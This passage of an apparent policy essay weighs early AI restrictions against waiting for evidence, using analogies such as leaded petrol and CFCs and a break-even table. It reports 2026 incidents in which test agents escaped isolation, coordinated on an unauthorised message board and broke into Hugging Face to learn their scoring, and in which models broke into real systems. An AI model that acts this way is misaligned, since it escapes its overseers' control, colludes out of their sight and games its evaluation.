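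Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an organisation would trust a reckless AI system with anything important, because the system would first have to work reliably on less important tasks. They say a system that ignored traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would be shut down. The AI Futures Project replies that companies are not that careful, and that humanity may get "exactly one chance" to handle the greatest danger.

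The historical cases cannot settle how dangerous AI is. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such a case is not evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous. One of Alexander's readers asked whether physicists should also have stopped building particle colliders, since somebody can always imagine one destroying the universe. The danger of AI has to be judged from evidence about how AI systems behave, just as the case against CFCs came from chemistry.

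### How quickly harm would follow

Leaded petrol did its damage over decades, so a government that acted five years late could still prevent most of it. In March 2020, responding to Covid one week late probably led to thousands of additional deaths in England. The argument for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore much stronger if harm from AI would grow as quickly as an epidemic than if it would build up slowly, as the harm from lead did.

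The AI Futures Project thinks AI is spreading quickly. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and it expects AI that improves AI to speed up change further. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of such self-improvement by 2028 at 60%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that using a chatbot differs from reorganising a hospital around it, which takes years. That is a good reason to expect the economy to change slowly. The same reasoning does not apply to attacks, as they acknowledge in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because a criminal can use a new model at once without persuading any organisation to adopt it. Some uses of AI may therefore cause harm sooner than others, so a government could reasonably wait for evidence about AI in hiring while acting early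 on AI that finds security flaws.

### What people would use instead

People lost little from the ban on CFC spray cans because butane worked just as well, but they lost a lot from giving up reactors around 1980 because the usual alternative was coal. For AI, the loss depends on what a government restricts. If it delays one new model, people can use last year's model or a competitor's. If it stops all progress, there may be no substitute for discoveries that only better AI could make, though AI Impacts expects progress in other fields, such as fusion, to continue.

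Close substitutes make a restriction less costly, but they can also make it less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government holds back a new model for four months until a free one catches up. Users lose $5 billion of benefits a month, or $20 billion altogether. The model would also let criminals carry out a cyberattack costing $1 trillion. The break-even probability of an attack depends on what hospitals, banks and power companies do with the four months:

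| Share of the loss that repairs prevent | Break-even probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| None | The delay never pays |

In the last case, criminals still attack, just four months later. A short restriction is therefore much more useful if somebody uses the time to build resilience, so the two policies work better together than one might think from the debate between their supporters.

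### The break-ins of summer 2026

Officials find it easier to act before much damage occurs if the harm is visible and has an obvious cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car's brakes fail, people know whom to blame, but researchers still disagree about whether social media harms its users. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The harm from leaded petrol was also hard to identify, because nobody could see that a child had lost 5 IQ points.

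In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

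*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's own models broke into real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

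People who fear delay can infer that the danger is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI agents have acted against their developers' intentions in large numbers and outside the limits of a test. These incidents weaken the argument that reckless systems will fail safely in testing, because the tests caused the harm. If a much worse incident follows, a later inquiry will probably count the summer of 2026 as an early warning. But the break-ins don't show that AI systems want power or could keep it. The companies had given these agents hacking tasks, and doing well on a test is a much narrower goal than taking over the world.

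People who fear overreaction can point out that investigators discovered the break-ins, worked out what had happened and published their findings within months. Better isolation would have prevented at least some of the break-ins, and engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from such failures. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) concedes in its subtitle that AI systems "still pose risks", and some future failures may be harder to detect and contain. The agents involved in the break-ins were not trying to conceal a long-term plan, so catching them is little evidence that anyone would catch a system that was.

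### Two models withdrawn by order

Limits on CFCs were fairly easy to enforce because few companies made CFCs and scientists could detect cheating. AI has some similar bottlenecks. AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, and that training a leading model takes a lot of expensive, traceable hardware.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the methods are widely known, that training keeps getting cheaper, and that a finished model is just a file. AI therefore has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and lasting control would require increasingly intrusive rules about what people may publish. Both sides are partly right, because governments can probably delay the first company that builds a more powerful system but will find it much harder to stop others from copying it.

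A US export-control order from 2026 offers a limited test of whether the historical cases carry over to AI. The government issued the order on 12 June, and Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had reviewed national security concerns, but Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls.

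Supporters of restriction can infer that a government is able to take a leading American model off the market quickly and reverse the decision within three weeks. Europe's halt to approvals of modified crops, by contrast, lasted almost six years. The speed of reversal matters for the argument about irreversible choices because a mistaken restriction does less damage if it ends soon. But the order applied to one company that runs its models on computers it controls. It doesn't show that a government could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, or keep a capability out of circulation for years.

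Critics can infer that the order had at least two of the three features of extraordinary intervention, since it burdened a company rather than anyone who had misused the models, and it came from the executive without a new law. Those features do not establish that it was an overreaction. The government may have lifted the restrictions because the danger never existed, because Anthropic fixed something, or because of political pressure. Without the department's reasons, nobody outside can compare the restrictions with the danger they were meant to prevent, and other regulators cannot learn from the case.
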